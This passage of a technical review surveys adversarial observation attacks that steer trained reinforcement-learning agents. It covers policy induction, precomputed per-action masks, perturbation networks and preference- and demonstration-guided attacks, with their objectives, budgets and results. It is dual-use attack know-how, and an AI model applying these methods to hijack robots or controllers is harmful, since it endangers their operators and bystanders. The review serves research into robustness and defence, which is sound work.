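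An earlier version of the paper was open to this error because its constraint model scored the action together with the false observation. Its main theorem says that a high enough score implies that this pair violates the true constraint. But the victim takes the action from its true state, so the pair never occurs in the world.

The attack targets the set of states whose observations the constraint model rates as unsafe, so the attacker does not choose between leaving the road and hitting something. Replacing $\hat{c}$ with the negative distance to a target state would steer the agent to one chosen state, but the experiments did not include this.

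### Does the attack cause violations?

The tests used a simulated car and drone, which had to run along a track or circle, and a vehicle on one map of the driving simulator MetaDrive. Each of the five victims was attacked with three perturbation budgets, from 0.003 to 0.007 for MetaDrive and from 0.01 to 0.2 for the other tasks. The budgets apply to raw measurements in different units, so they can't be compared between tasks.

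In 12 of the 15 combinations, the demonstration-guided attack caused a higher safety cost than any baseline available to an attacker with the same access to the victim, such as random perturbations. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that could use the victim's own estimates of future reward and cost. This is a strong result for an attacker who cannot query the victim. In the other three combinations, the recordings and the three models gave no advantage over the simple baselines.

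The total safety cost can also understate the damage. A vehicle that violates a rule in 20 per cent of its steps over a full episode of 300 has a cost of 60. If an attack makes it violate the rule in 80 per cent of its steps but it crashes after 50 steps, the cost is only 40. The paper therefore argues for reporting the rate of violations per step and the rate of early endings along with the total.

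The earlier version tested other robots, a four-legged ant and a rolling ball, for 50 episodes per setting. The table compares the average cost without an attack to the highest cost the attack achieved.

| Task | What counts as unsafe | Cost without attack | Cost under attack | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | Moving too fast | 23.6 | over 65 | 0.1 |
| Ant, position | Entering a forbidden area | 77.9 | about 500 | 0.1 |
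| Ball, running | Leaving a corridor or moving too fast | 146.0 | about 180 | 0.2 |
| Ball, circling | Leaving a circular boundary | 0 | about 70 | 0.2 |

The circling ball gives the clearest evidence because its controller never broke the rule without an attack. The running ball's cost was already 146 before the attack, which raised it by less than a quarter. The ant with the speed limit also exceeded its permitted cost of 20 before the attack, although the paper describes all four controllers as well trained within their limits.

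The learned constraint did not transfer well to a different attack method. The earlier version tested it in an existing attack that normally uses the victim's own estimate of future cost, and compared the result with the same attack guided by the true constraint. For the circling ball, the violation rate stayed at 0 up to a budget of 0.2 and reached 0.7 per cent at 0.3, against 6 per cent with the true constraint. For the ant with the speed limit, the rate was 100 per cent at every budget, which the paper reports as a success, but the cost was between 23 and 25, about the same as without an attack. The true constraint did no better. For the ant with the forbidden area, the average cost under attack was between 42 and 68, below the 77.9 without one, but costs in this task varied so widely between episodes that the difference may be chance.

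## Can an attacker make an agent copy another policy action by action?

The enchanting attack and the attacks on continuous controls both need a model that predicts where an action will lead. An attacker who already has a policy for the wanted behaviour doesn't need such a model, because that policy learned in training which actions lead where. At each step, the attacker gives the true observation to this target policy, sees which action it chooses, and perturbs the victim's observation so that the victim takes the same action.

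### Policy induction during training

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, used a second policy in this way, but against a victim that was still learning. A DQN agent learns by moving its estimate of an action's value towards

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1}, a')$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is an older copy of the agent's own network. The attacker perturbs $s_{t+1}$ so that $\hat{Q}$ gives the highest value to the action that the attacker's policy would take there. Over many updates, this should push the victim towards the attacker's policy.

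The attacker cannot see the victim's weights, so it trains a replica on the same observations and uses the replica to compute the perturbations. To test whether perturbations carry over from one network to another, Behzadan and Munir took 100 recorded observations from a Pong agent and tried to force a randomly chosen wrong action in each. One method succeeded every time, and more than 70 per cent of its perturbations also affected a second network. But the second network had learned from the same recordings as the first, and Behzadan and Munir do not say whether it took the same wrong action.

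For the main experiment, Behzadan and Munir trained a policy to lose at Pong and used it to attack a learning agent. The victim's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked learner and stayed there. This doesn't show that the victim copied the policy, because an agent that had failed to learn would lose too. Behzadan and Munir don't report how many of the victim's actions matched the policy's. They also don't report how the victim played once the perturbations stopped, which would have shown whether it had learned to lose or was only responding to false inputs.

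### Making a weak player play well

Hussenot and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by making their victims play better. The victims were trained DQN agents, and the target policies came from Rainbow, a later algorithm that usually scores higher. In the 2019 version of their paper, the attacker computes a new perturbation $\eta$ for every frame $o_i$:

$$\min_\eta \; \text{KL}\big(\mathbb{1}_{a^\dagger} \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \,|\, f(\tilde{o}_{1:i-1},\, o_i+\eta))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\eta\| \le \epsilon$$

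Here $a^\dagger$ is the action Rainbow would take, $\tilde{o}_{1:i-1}$ are the earlier frames, which the attacker has already altered, and $f$ stacks the frames into the victim's input. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Since $\mathbb{1}_{a^\dagger}$ puts all its probability on $a^\dagger$, the divergence reduces to $-\log \pi(a^\dagger|\cdot)$, which falls as the victim gives $a^\dagger$ more probability.

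A DQN agent outputs estimated values instead of probabilities. Most tiny perturbations don't change which action it chooses, so the choice provides no gradient to follow. Hussenot and colleagues therefore used a softmax to convert the values into probabilities, which are higher for higher-valued actions and change smoothly with the input.

They called these attacks "helpful" and also tried them on an untrained network with random weights. The table shows roughly how large a perturbation, in grey levels out of 255, each victim needed to score as well as Rainbow.

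| Game | Trained DQN | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 1.5 (almost as well) | 5 |
| HERO | 1.5 (almost as well) | 10 |
| Air Raid | 0.5 | more than 3 |

These numbers limit either the largest change to any pixel or the root mean square change over the frame, depending on the version of the attack. In the second case, single pixels can change by more than the limit. The trained victims scored best when more than 95 per cent of their actions matched Rainbow's.

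A network with random weights has not learned to play Space Invaders, so all the skill in its play comes from Rainbow. The attacker encodes Rainbow's chosen action in the perturbation, and the victim's network converts it into a button press. The experiment therefore shows how completely an attacker can control a network, but it is not evidence of hidden abilities in the victim.

With a large enough perturbation, the untrained network matched Rainbow's choice 90 per cent of the time. It had not learned the game, so this match can't be explained by similar training. Similar training might partly explain the results on trained victims. DQN and Rainbow both learned to score highly in the same game, so they would agree on some actions without any attack, and the attacker might only have to correct the rest.

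The two versions of the paper disagree about which victim is easier to control. The 2019 version calls the untrained network harder because it needed larger perturbations. The final version, which Hussenot and colleagues published in 2020 as *CopyCAT*, calls it easier because even the single-step gradient method could make it follow Rainbow. Both may be right if a random network reacts weakly to small changes, but regularly enough for one gradient step to point in the right direction.

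### One precomputed mask per action

Computing a perturbation for every frame takes time, so Hussenot and colleagues also looked for one fixed pattern, or mask, for each action. Adding the "left" mask to a frame should make the victim go left whatever is on the screen. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the attacker can prepare all the masks in advance. During the game, the attacker only has to run the target policy and add the mask for that policy's action to the newest frame.

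In the 2019 version, the mask $\eta$ for an action $a$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \in D,\; u \sim U(-\beta,\beta)}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\mathbb{1}_{a} \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \,|\, f(o_{1:i-1}+u,\; o_i+\eta))\big) + \alpha\|\eta\|_2^2\Big]$$

The average runs over a set $D$ of recorded observations, so the mask has to work on many different frames. The last term keeps the mask small. The random noise $u$, of up to 50 grey levels per pixel, represents the masks that the attacker will already have added to the older frames in the stack, which are not known in advance.

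The set $D$ contained 25 episodes played by the victim and 25 played by Rainbow. The victim's episodes show only what it sees when nobody interferes. Once the attack works, the victim follows Rainbow's path and may reach parts of the game that it never reached by itself. Masks trained only on the victim's episodes could fail there.

This precaution turned out to be unnecessary in the games they tested. For the final version, they trained the masks on 10,000 observations from the victim alone, without adding noise to the older frames:

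$$\max_{\delta_a} \; \mathbb{E}_{o \in D}\big[\log \pi(a \,|\, f(o_t+\delta_a,\; o_{1:t-1})) - \alpha\|\delta_a\|_2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_a\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

(The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, but it should be a minus, because the term is meant to keep the masks small.) The masks still worked on frames unlike those in the recordings. Hussenot and colleagues suspect that each mask shifts all observations into a region where the victim always chooses the same action.

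### How closely did the victims follow?

With the 2019 masks, more than 95 per cent of the victims' actions matched Rainbow's, and the victims reached Rainbow's score. The final version raised this to more than 99 per cent. Hussenot and colleagues tested it on Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, with five victims per game and 80 episodes per victim. With the single-step gradient method, limited to the newest frame like the masks, about 75 per cent of actions matched in Space Invaders, and the victims never reached Rainbow's score.

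The last few per cent of the match matter a great deal. One setting of the masks produced an 85 per cent match in Space Invaders, but the victim still scored lower than Rainbow. At 15 decisions a second, that is about two wrong actions every second, compared with one every seven seconds at a 99 per cent match.

A score measures behaviour only indirectly, because two players can earn the same score in different ways. A match of 99 per cent makes that unlikely here.

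The high match also shows that nearly every action Rainbow chose was in the victim's forceable action set. Other actions may not have been. Rainbow does not play to lose, so the experiment did not test whether the masks can make a trained victim walk into danger that its own policy strongly favors avoiding. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) defines the set of all policies that perturbations within the budget can produce in a given victim. The victim can only partly copy a target policy outside this set.

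### How visible are the masks?

The 2019 masks are visible to the naked eye. The one shown for Space Invaders changes some pixels by up to 75 of 255 grey levels and has a Euclidean norm of 352.6. Changing only 22 of the 7,056 pixels by 75 levels each would give about the same norm. Hussenot and colleagues describe the masks as close to zero almost everywhere and say the masks would not affect how well a person plays, but they report no test with human players.

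The final masks are fainter. The victims consistently followed Rainbow once the masks could change each pixel by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 10 grey levels. One example mask, limited to 0.03 per pixel, has a norm of 0.78, or 199 on the 0–255 scale.

Making an agent copy another policy seems to take several times as large a change to its input as making it play badly. Tekgul and colleagues computed fixed masks that only had to make Atari agents take wrong actions. With a limit of 0.01, these masks reduced nearly every agent they tested to its worst possible score. The comparison is rough because the games differed and some of the masks covered all four frames in the stack.

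### Can the attacker keep up with the game?

In Pong, Tekgul and colleagues took 0.027 milliseconds to add a precomputed mask to the input, about a fiftieth of the time for a single-gradient attack. Preparing the masks took 36 to 138 seconds against the DQN agent, but an attacker can do this before the game. Their attacks were untargeted, so they did not have to run a target policy. The DQN victim needed about 0.4 milliseconds to choose and carry out an action, so if the target policy is a network of similar size, an attack with one mask per action would also take about 0.4 of the roughly 16 milliseconds available per frame.

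An attacker may have time to compute a new perturbation for every frame, since about a dozen gradient steps fit into a frame of Pong. In two simulated walking tasks Tekgul and colleagues tested, the attacker had 7.9 milliseconds per time step, and a single-gradient attack took 0.31 to 0.35 milliseconds, so more than 20 gradient steps would fit. The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks*, which takes 25 gradient steps per decision, also ran on a physical mobile robot. Speed no longer seems to be the main obstacle to attacking small networks that read a few dozen measurements.

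Precomputed masks keep their advantage for large networks that process camera images, because each gradient step takes longer as the victim's network grows, while the time to add a mask stays the same. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later attack that decides separately when and how to intervene, and takes its perturbations from a database prepared in advance. An attacker can also train a network to generate the perturbations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, notes that this network needs only one forward pass per observation.

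### What the attacker must already have

The attacker can only make the agent do what the target policy can do. Hussenot and colleagues could download trained Rainbow agents, but an attacker who wants to take over a delivery robot would first have to train or program a policy that can carry out the planned misuse. This is easier if the behaviour is simple, and a policy that always brakes needs no training.

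The attacker also needs the victim's weights to compute the masks. In a preliminary test on Air Raid, Hussenot and colleagues instead used four substitute DQN agents trained with the same algorithm as the victim. They computed each mask to work on random weighted averages of the substitutes' outputs. For each action, they made 100 masks and kept the one that worked best on the victim. The attack worked, though less well than with the victim's own weights. It still required many queries to the victim, and Hussenot and colleagues warn that agents trained with the same algorithm can respond very differently to the same input.

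In tests on robot policies trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, fixed perturbations also transferred unevenly. In one task in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025), a perturbation computed on a plain imitation network cut the success rate of a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, to 31 per cent, compared with 99 per cent under random noise. Another type of policy succeeded 91 per cent of the time under the perturbation and 93 per cent under random noise. These rates measure only whether the robot failed at its task. Making it take particular actions would require the two networks to be more alike.

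Yamabe and colleagues trained a perturbation generator on recordings of the wanted behaviour, so the attacker needs neither the victim's weights nor a finished target policy, though the training has to involve the victim.

Precomputed masks also depend on a short list of actions. A four-legged robot with eight joints has no such list. Even if the attacker allowed only three torques per joint, there would be $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations, each needing its own mask. Complex images seem to be less of a problem. Hussenot and colleagues computed a mask on 80 ordinary photographs to make an image classifier label them as a tiger shark, and it worked on 88 per cent of the other 920. But the classifier labelled each photograph only once, whereas an agent acts repeatedly. If a mask failed 12 per cent of the time at the speed of an Atari game, the victim would nearly twice a second take an action the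 attacker didn't choose.

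## Can an attacker train perturbations that give the agent a new goal?

An attacker who knows only the outcome they want can train a network to produce the perturbations, rewarding it when the victim does what the attacker wants. Unlike making the agent copy another policy, this doesn't require the attacker to have that policy already. The victim becomes part of the environment in which the network learns, as in McMahan and colleagues' account of the attacker's decision process. The attacker can express the goal as a reward function, preferences between pairs of behaviours, or recordings of the wanted behaviour.

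### A network in front of the victim

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, placed a second network $g_\theta$ between an Atari game and a trained DQN agent. It takes the agent's stack of four frames $x$ and outputs a perturbation of the same size, so the victim computes its action values from $x + g_\theta(x)$. They treated the two networks as a single DQN and trained it on the attacker's reward $r^A$:

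$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r^A_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\phi(x_{t+1}+g_{\theta'}(x_{t+1}),\, a') - Q_\phi(x_t+g_\theta(x_t),\, a_t)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta'$ is an older copy of $\theta$. The gradients pass back through the victim's layers, but training updates only $\theta$, not the victim's parameters $\phi$.

Suppose moving the paddle up leads to an outcome worth 0.8 under the attacker's reward, but the victim's output for "up" is 0.3. Training adjusts the perturbation so that this output rises towards 0.8. Matching this value is more than the attack needs, because the victim's behaviour depends only on which output is highest.

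The attacker doesn't have to decide which action to force, because training favours whichever actions earn the most reward out of those the perturbations can cause. If the perturbations can't make the victim turn left at one crossroads, the network can learn to make it turn left at the next. An attack that copies a fixed policy step by step has no such alternative when the policy calls for an action that the perturbations can't cause.

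The attacker needs the victim's gradients only during training. Afterwards, each perturbation takes one pass through $g_\theta$.

A final layer shrinks any perturbation whose Euclidean norm exceeds $28{,}224\,\epsilon$. The main experiment set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$, which allows a norm of about 2.8 on the 0–1 brightness scale, or about 4 of 255 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly over the stack. Tretschk and colleagues describe the perturbations as visible but too weak to disturb a human player. The network alters all four frames in the stack, so the attacker must also be able to rewrite frames the agent has already stored.

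### Changing where a Pong agent aims

Tretschk and colleagues attacked eight Pong agents, three downloaded and five they had trained themselves. The attacker's reward was 1 whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen, whether or not the opponent was there to return it. Each agent got its own perturbation network and then played 40,000 frames from each of five random seeds.

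Without an attack, the victims hit the centre about 100 times in 40,000 frames, as a by-product of trying to win. Five new agents trained from scratch to hit the centre hit it far more often, and the attacked victims matched them. The new agents are a good benchmark because they show roughly how well a DQN can do when it is trained directly for that goal.

However, this goal suits the attack in two ways. The victim already hits the centre about once every 400 frames, so the perturbation network earns rewards from the start of training. The attacker also wants the victim to keep returning the ball, which it already does well, and only has to change where the ball goes. The experiment did not test a goal that conflicts with the victim's own, such as missing the ball on purpose.

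Raising the budget from 0 to $10^{-5}$ increased the number of centre hits, but above $10^{-4}$ the results varied much more. Tretschk and colleagues suspect that training became unstable. A larger budget can't make the best possible attack worse, so in the weaker runs training failed to find a good attack. A defender could easily mistake that failure for robustness.

They also tested an attack that forces one action at a time, adapted from Behzadan and Munir's policy induction. One of the agents trained to hit the centre chose an action for each frame, and the attack used a single gradient sign step to try to make the victim take it. This worked 49 to 61 per cent of the time on the downloaded agents and 86 to 95 per cent of the time on the other five. The attack earned about as much centre reward as the trained network on those five, but less on the downloaded agents.

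The downloaded agents had trained on 200 million frames instead of 80 million and took fewer random actions late in training. Tretschk and colleagues think this made them harder to fool with a single gradient step. The result doesn't show that a trained network beats step-by-step forcing in general, because a better forcing method might have matched it. Hussenot and colleagues' precomputed masks forced actions far more reliably than a single gradient step did.

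### Writing a target state as a reward

Tretschk and colleagues point out that a reward can encode a target state, which makes their attack more general than the enchanting attack. They didn't test this, but Yamabe and colleagues still classify the method as an enchanting attack.

The obvious encoding pays 1 on arrival at the target and 0 everywhere else. If the unattacked victim never goes near the target, an untrained perturbation network may never earn anything, and then it has nothing to learn from. An attacker can get around this by paying for progress. Let $d(s, s_g)$ be the distance from state $s$ to the target $s_g$, and let the reward at each step be the reduction in that distance. Over $H$ steps the rewards add up to

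$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big[d(s_t, s_g) - d(s_{t+1}, s_g)\big] = d(s_0, s_g) - d(s_H, s_g)$$

Without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel, so the total depends only on where the victim starts and ends. A car that has to drive 100 metres away from a junction to get around a one-way street loses 100 points and earns them back later. With discounting, it would earn back slightly less than it lost.

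The distance has to measure what the attacker cares about. Distance between images would bring back the enchanting attack's problem with small objects. If the victim must be at the target at exactly step $H$, the perturbation network would also need the number of remaining steps as an input, since the last four frames don't contain it.

### Learning the goal from preferences

Some behaviours are easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula, so the attack in *RAT* starts from comparisons. A labeller looks at pairs of short recordings and picks the one in each pair that is closer to the behaviour the attacker wants.

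1. **A reward model.** A network $\hat{r}$ assigns a reward to every step. In the usual form of this technique, the probability that the labeller prefers recording $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_0$ is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_0) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma_0)} + e^{\hat{R}(\sigma_1)}}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the total reward of a recording. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model gives the better recording a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. Training adjusts $\hat{r}$ to make the labeller's actual choices as probable as possible.

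2. **An intention policy.** A policy $\pi_\theta$ learns by reinforcement learning to maximise $\hat{r}$. It controls the robot directly and receives true observations, so it can learn the wanted behaviour without having to work through the victim.

3. **An adversary.** A network with parameters $\alpha$ perturbs the victim's observations. If $\tilde{\pi}_\alpha$ is the victim's behaviour under attack, the adversary minimises

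$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[h_\omega(s)\, D_{KL}\big(\tilde{\pi}_\alpha(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\big]$$

which pulls the victim's action probabilities towards the intention policy's.

4. **A weighting function.** The factor $h_\omega(s)$ determines how much a mismatch in state $s$ counts.

The weights are useful because the adversary usually can't match the intention policy in every state. If an attacker wants a car to reach a certain junction, a small steering error on a straight road matters less than a wrong turn.

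Bai and colleagues learn the weights from a second loss, which is low when the attacked victim takes actions that are valuable under the learned reward. For each state, they compare the gradient of the mismatch in that state with the gradient of the second loss, both taken with respect to $\alpha$. If the two point in similar directions, reducing the mismatch there also makes the victim's actions more valuable to the attacker, so the state's weight goes up. The weight goes down if the gradients point in opposite directions. Training alternates between updating the adversary and updating the weights.

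### How well preferences worked

The main tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each victim had trained for a million steps with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous control. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make the arm move an object to a target far from the intended one, and the attack succeeded if the object ended up within 5 centimetres of the attacker's target. In the other, the attacker tried to make the arm do the opposite of the victim's task, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The perturbation limit capped how much the attacker could change each number in the observation.

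Bai and colleagues compared their attack with SA-RL, which trains an adversary by ordinary reinforcement learning, and PA-AD, the attack from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, which first chooses how the victim's policy should change and then computes a perturbation to cause that change. Both originally minimised the victim's reward. Bai and colleagues replaced that objective with the attacker's goal, using either the reward model learned from preferences or the true reward for the attacker's task. The table gives success rates in per cent and shows only the better of the two baselines in each case.

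| Attacker's aim | Task | *RAT* | Best baseline, learned reward | Best baseline, true reward | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place | Door lock | 87 | 39.5 | 76.5 | 0 |
| Wrong place | Window close | 72.5 | 23.5 | 99 | 0 |
| Wrong place | Drawer close | 76 | 4 | 57.5 | 0 |
| Wrong place | Faucet close | 91 | 4.5 | 66.5 | 0 |
| Opposite task | Door lock | 99 | 10 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Opposite task | Window close | 99 | 55 | 63 | 5.5 |
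| Opposite task | Drawer close | 92 | 79 | 88.5 | 0 |
| Opposite task | Faucet close | 96 | 32 | 19 | 0.5 |

The preference-based attack beat every baseline in seven of the eight tests, even though some baselines had access to the true reward. The low success rates under random noise also show that the victims rarely performed the target behaviours by accident. Some margins are uncertain. The 72.5 per cent success rate on the window task has a standard deviation of 40 points, and the lead on the opposite drawer task is small compared with the spread.

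Most of the success came from the intention policy. When Bai and colleagues removed it, success rates on four tasks fell from 81–99 per cent to 0–22 per cent. They attribute this to the loss of the data the policy provides, since an adversary that starts from the victim's ordinary behaviour rarely reaches the states that the wanted behaviour passes through. Removing the weighting function did much less harm. Success fell by 1, 8 and 11 percentage points on three tasks and rose by 5 on the fourth.

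In these tests, a program rather than a human supplied the preference labels, and it never made a mistake. Such a program needs a measurable definition of the wanted behaviour, which an attacker who resorts to preferences lacks. The results therefore show what the method can do with perfect labels, whereas human labellers would disagree or get tired.

Bai and colleagues also attacked two publicly available expert Decision Transformers, each controlling a different simulated body. These agents learn from recorded episodes instead of by trial and error, and choose each action from a history of states, actions and rewards. Under attack, the Cheetah ran backwards and did a kind of push-up, while the Walker balanced on one foot and seemed to dance with one leg raised. These examples are the best argument for using preferences, because it would be hard to write a reward function for dancing. But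 the evidence consists of pictures and the videos that accompany *RAT*, without success rates, so it shows that perturbations can produce such behaviour in these agents but not how often they do.

### Learning the goal from demonstrations

Yamabe and colleagues replaced both the reward and the preferences with recordings of the wanted behaviour. In their behaviour imitation attack, an adversarial policy $\nu$ receives the true state $s$ and chooses the false state $\hat{s}$ that the victim will observe. The victim's behaviour under attack is then

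$$(\pi \circ \nu)(a|s) = \sum_{\hat{s}} \nu(\hat{s}|s)\,\pi(a|\hat{s})$$

and the attacker looks for the $\nu$ that brings $\pi \circ \nu$ as close as possible to the target policy $\pi_{tgt}$.

Ordinary imitation learning would adjust the imitator's parameters by gradient descent. Here the imitator includes the victim, whose gradients the attacker doesn't have. Yamabe and colleagues get around this by turning the mismatch into a reward for $\nu$, with the victim as part of the environment. One version builds on generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the imitator from the demonstrator. The objective is

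$$\min_\nu \max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\circ\nu}[\log q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{tgt}}[\log(1-q(s,a))]$$

where $q(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate that a pair of state and action came from the attacked victim. Training repeats three steps:

1. Attack the victim with the current $\nu$, and record the true states and the actions it takes.
2. Train $q$ towards 1 on these pairs and towards 0 on pairs from the demonstrations.
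3. Give $\nu$ a reward of $-\log q(s,a)$ for each pair, and improve it by reinforcement learning.

(In the printed algorithm, the second sum in the discriminator's update has the wrong sign, which would push $q$ up for both groups.)

If the discriminator assigns a 90 per cent probability that a pair came from the attacked victim, the reward is 0.11. At 50 per cent it is 0.69, and at 10 per cent it is 2.3. The adversarial policy therefore receives the most reward when the victim's behaviour resembles the demonstrations.

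This black-box version requires the attacker to see the victim's actions. In the no-box version, the discriminator compares pairs of successive states, so the attacker doesn't need to see the victim's or the demonstrator's actions. The name "no-box" is slightly misleading, because the attacker must still feed the victim false observations throughout training and watch what happens.

### Some goals were out of reach

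Yamabe and colleagues used five pairs of opposite Meta-World tasks, in which the observation has 39 numbers and the action has four. Each victim had learned one task of a pair, and the attacker wanted it to do the other. The attacker had 20 demonstration episodes from a policy fully trained on the wanted task, and could change each number in the observation by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows success rates in per cent over 50 episodes. SA-RL again trained on the true reward for the attacker's task. The step-by-step attack had access to the victim's gradients and the policy trained on the wanted task. At each time step, it took 30 gradient steps to make the victim's action match that policy's action.

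| What the attacker wants | Imitation, black-box | Imitation, no-box | SA-RL, true reward | Step-by-step | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 72 | 74 | 100 | 8 | 0 |
| Open window | 12 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Close drawer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 22 |
| Open drawer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close faucet | 68 | 60 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| Open faucet | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press handle | 100 | 100 | 98 | 16 | 2 |
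| Pull handle | 100 | 100 | 92 | 6 | 0 |
| Lock door | 50 | 42 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Unlock door | 64 | 62 | 68 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the ten tasks, the black-box imitation attack and SA-RL both succeeded 58 per cent of the time, so the demonstrations were as useful to the attacker as the true reward function. When the attacker could not see the victim's actions, the average fell only to 55 per cent. Yamabe and colleagues explain that movement in these tasks is deterministic, so an attacker can largely infer an action from the states before and after it.

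Success varied widely between goals. Both imitation attacks and SA-RL achieved six of the ten goals at least 60 per cent of the time, but no attack opened the window, drawer or faucet more than 12 per cent of the time. None opened the drawer at all, though with 50 episodes the true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. Yamabe and colleagues attribute the weak results on opening the window, opening the drawer and locking the door to how differently the victim and the target policy behave in those tasks.

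They also raised the step-by-step attack's perturbation limit to 10 standard deviations, over thirty times the usual limit, but the result for opening the drawer still didn't improve. False observations that large are wildly unrealistic, so the limit probably doesn't fully explain the failure. A network that has learned only to push drawers shut may never produce the sequence of actions needed to pull one open. This isn't proof, because a better search could still find inputs that work.

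In the same experiments, the attacks look much more effective when measured by reward than by success rate. Under the black-box imitation attack, the victims earned 67 per cent of the target policy's reward for opening the faucet, but opened it only 12 per cent of the time. They earned 33 per cent of the reward for opening the drawer without ever opening it. Meta-World gives partial rewards for progress towards a goal, so a victim can earn substantial reward without completing the attacker's task.

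The success rates for closing the drawer need a different correction, because victims closed it 22 per cent of the time under random noise. The paper does not report how often unattacked victims closed it.

### Why step-by-step forcing did badly

The step-by-step attack averaged 11 per cent despite having more information than any of the trained attacks. Yamabe and colleagues found that it often failed to bring the victim's action close to the target action. They attribute this to the attack optimising each perturbation without regard to what comes later. A trained adversary can produce a poor match now if it leads to a state in which the victim is easier to steer.

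The attack's step size may also have limited it. Each of the 30 steps moved every number by a thirtieth of the budget, so a number could get from the centre of its range to the edge only if all 30 steps went in the same direction. Gradient attacks commonly use larger steps and clip the result, so the low average may partly reflect this version of the attack.

Hussenot and colleagues' high match rates are consistent with this. Their Atari victims chose from a short list of actions, and the attacker only had to get them to pick the intended one. Here the attacker had to bring four continuous numbers close to particular values at the same time.

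### Making an agent do better, and attacking images

In another experiment, Yamabe and colleagues stopped training three simulated robots early so that they ran at a moderate pace, and the attacker tried to make them run faster. Such an attack could be dangerous if the designers had limited the speed for safety. The black-box imitation attack raised the four-legged Ant's return from 3,027 to 4,423, close to the demonstrator's 4,574. HalfCheetah's return rose from 2,178 to 3,602 and Hopper's from 1,405 to 3,198, so a defender who watched only for falling returns would have missed the attack.

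SA-RL did better than imitation on the Ant and HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah it reached 4,023, above the demonstrator's 3,688, which imitation does not aim to exceed. Yamabe and colleagues add that even when the robot is already running well, the imitation attack keeps perturbing it to match the demonstrator's style, which can upset its balance.

The attack worked much less well on images. In MiniGrid, a simple maze, victims that received their coordinates as numbers scored 0.44 on an 8-by-8 grid without an attack and 0.94 under the imitation attack. When the victims received colour images and the attacker could change each value by 3 of 255 brightness levels, the score rose only from 0.37 to 0.48. PA-AD, which uses the victim's gradients, reached 0.92 under the same limit. So an attacker could steer the victims by changing the images, but couldn't learn how by trial and error. Without gradients,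 an attacker has to choose a value for every pixel and finds out only afterwards whether the combination helped.

This fits with the Pong results. Tretschk and colleagues also attacked images, and their perturbation network learned from gradients that passed through the victim.

### What the attacker has to supply

| | Tretschk and colleagues | *RAT* | Yamabe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the goal | Reward function | Preferences between recordings | Demonstrations |
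| Access to the victim in training | Gradients | Gradients | Observations, with or without actions |
| What the attacker trains | Perturbation network | Reward model, intention policy, adversary, weighting function | Adversarial policy, discriminator |
| Known cost | Over 40 million frames per victim | Thousands of labelled sequences | About 6 hours on one H100 graphics card |

The figure for labels is Yamabe and colleagues' estimate of what the preference method usually needs, and they consider the method impractical because it needs so many. The Pong attacker gradually reduced its random actions over the 40 million frames, and training continued after that. At 60 frames a second, 40 million frames is more than a week of play.

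Demonstrations take the least effort to provide if the attacker can perform the behaviour. In the tests, four episodes worked about as well as 20, but one was too few. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that an attacker could act out the behaviour several times, but they took their own demonstrations from trained policies and did not test the attack with a person's clumsier recordings.

The quality of the demonstrations matters more than their number. In the window-closing task, demonstrators that earned rewards of 803, 3,389 and 4,543 produced attacked victims that earned 777, 3,298 and 3,962, respectively. An attacker who uses a reward function instead is not limited by the demonstrator's performance, but has to write a function that rewards the intended behavior.

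Training the imitation attack took 6.2 hours, compared with 4.3 for SA-RL and 3.6 for PA-AD. Training an undefended victim from scratch took about two hours on the same type of hardware, so training the attack to change an agent's goal through its inputs took about three times as long as training the agent. The step-by-step attack needs no training but takes 37 seconds per episode, so running it for about 600 episodes takes as long as training the imitation attack.

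The attacker also needs a system on which to train the perturbations. If they have the victim's network, they can run a copy in a simulator. Otherwise they have to train on the victim itself for hours, while imperfect perturbations make it behave oddly. If the victim were a delivery robot, its owner would probably notice. The attacker could avoid this by buying an identical robot, provided that it runs the same network.

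*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* avoids this by training its attack without the victim, but the attack can only push the victim towards states that look unsafe.

### Are reward-minimising attacks fair baselines?

Suppose the victim is a robot arm that has learned to open a window, and the attacker wants it to close the window. A reward-minimising attack succeeds fully if the arm never touches the window, but that outcome would score zero for closing it. A new attack that beat this one would show only that aiming at a target works better than not aiming at it.

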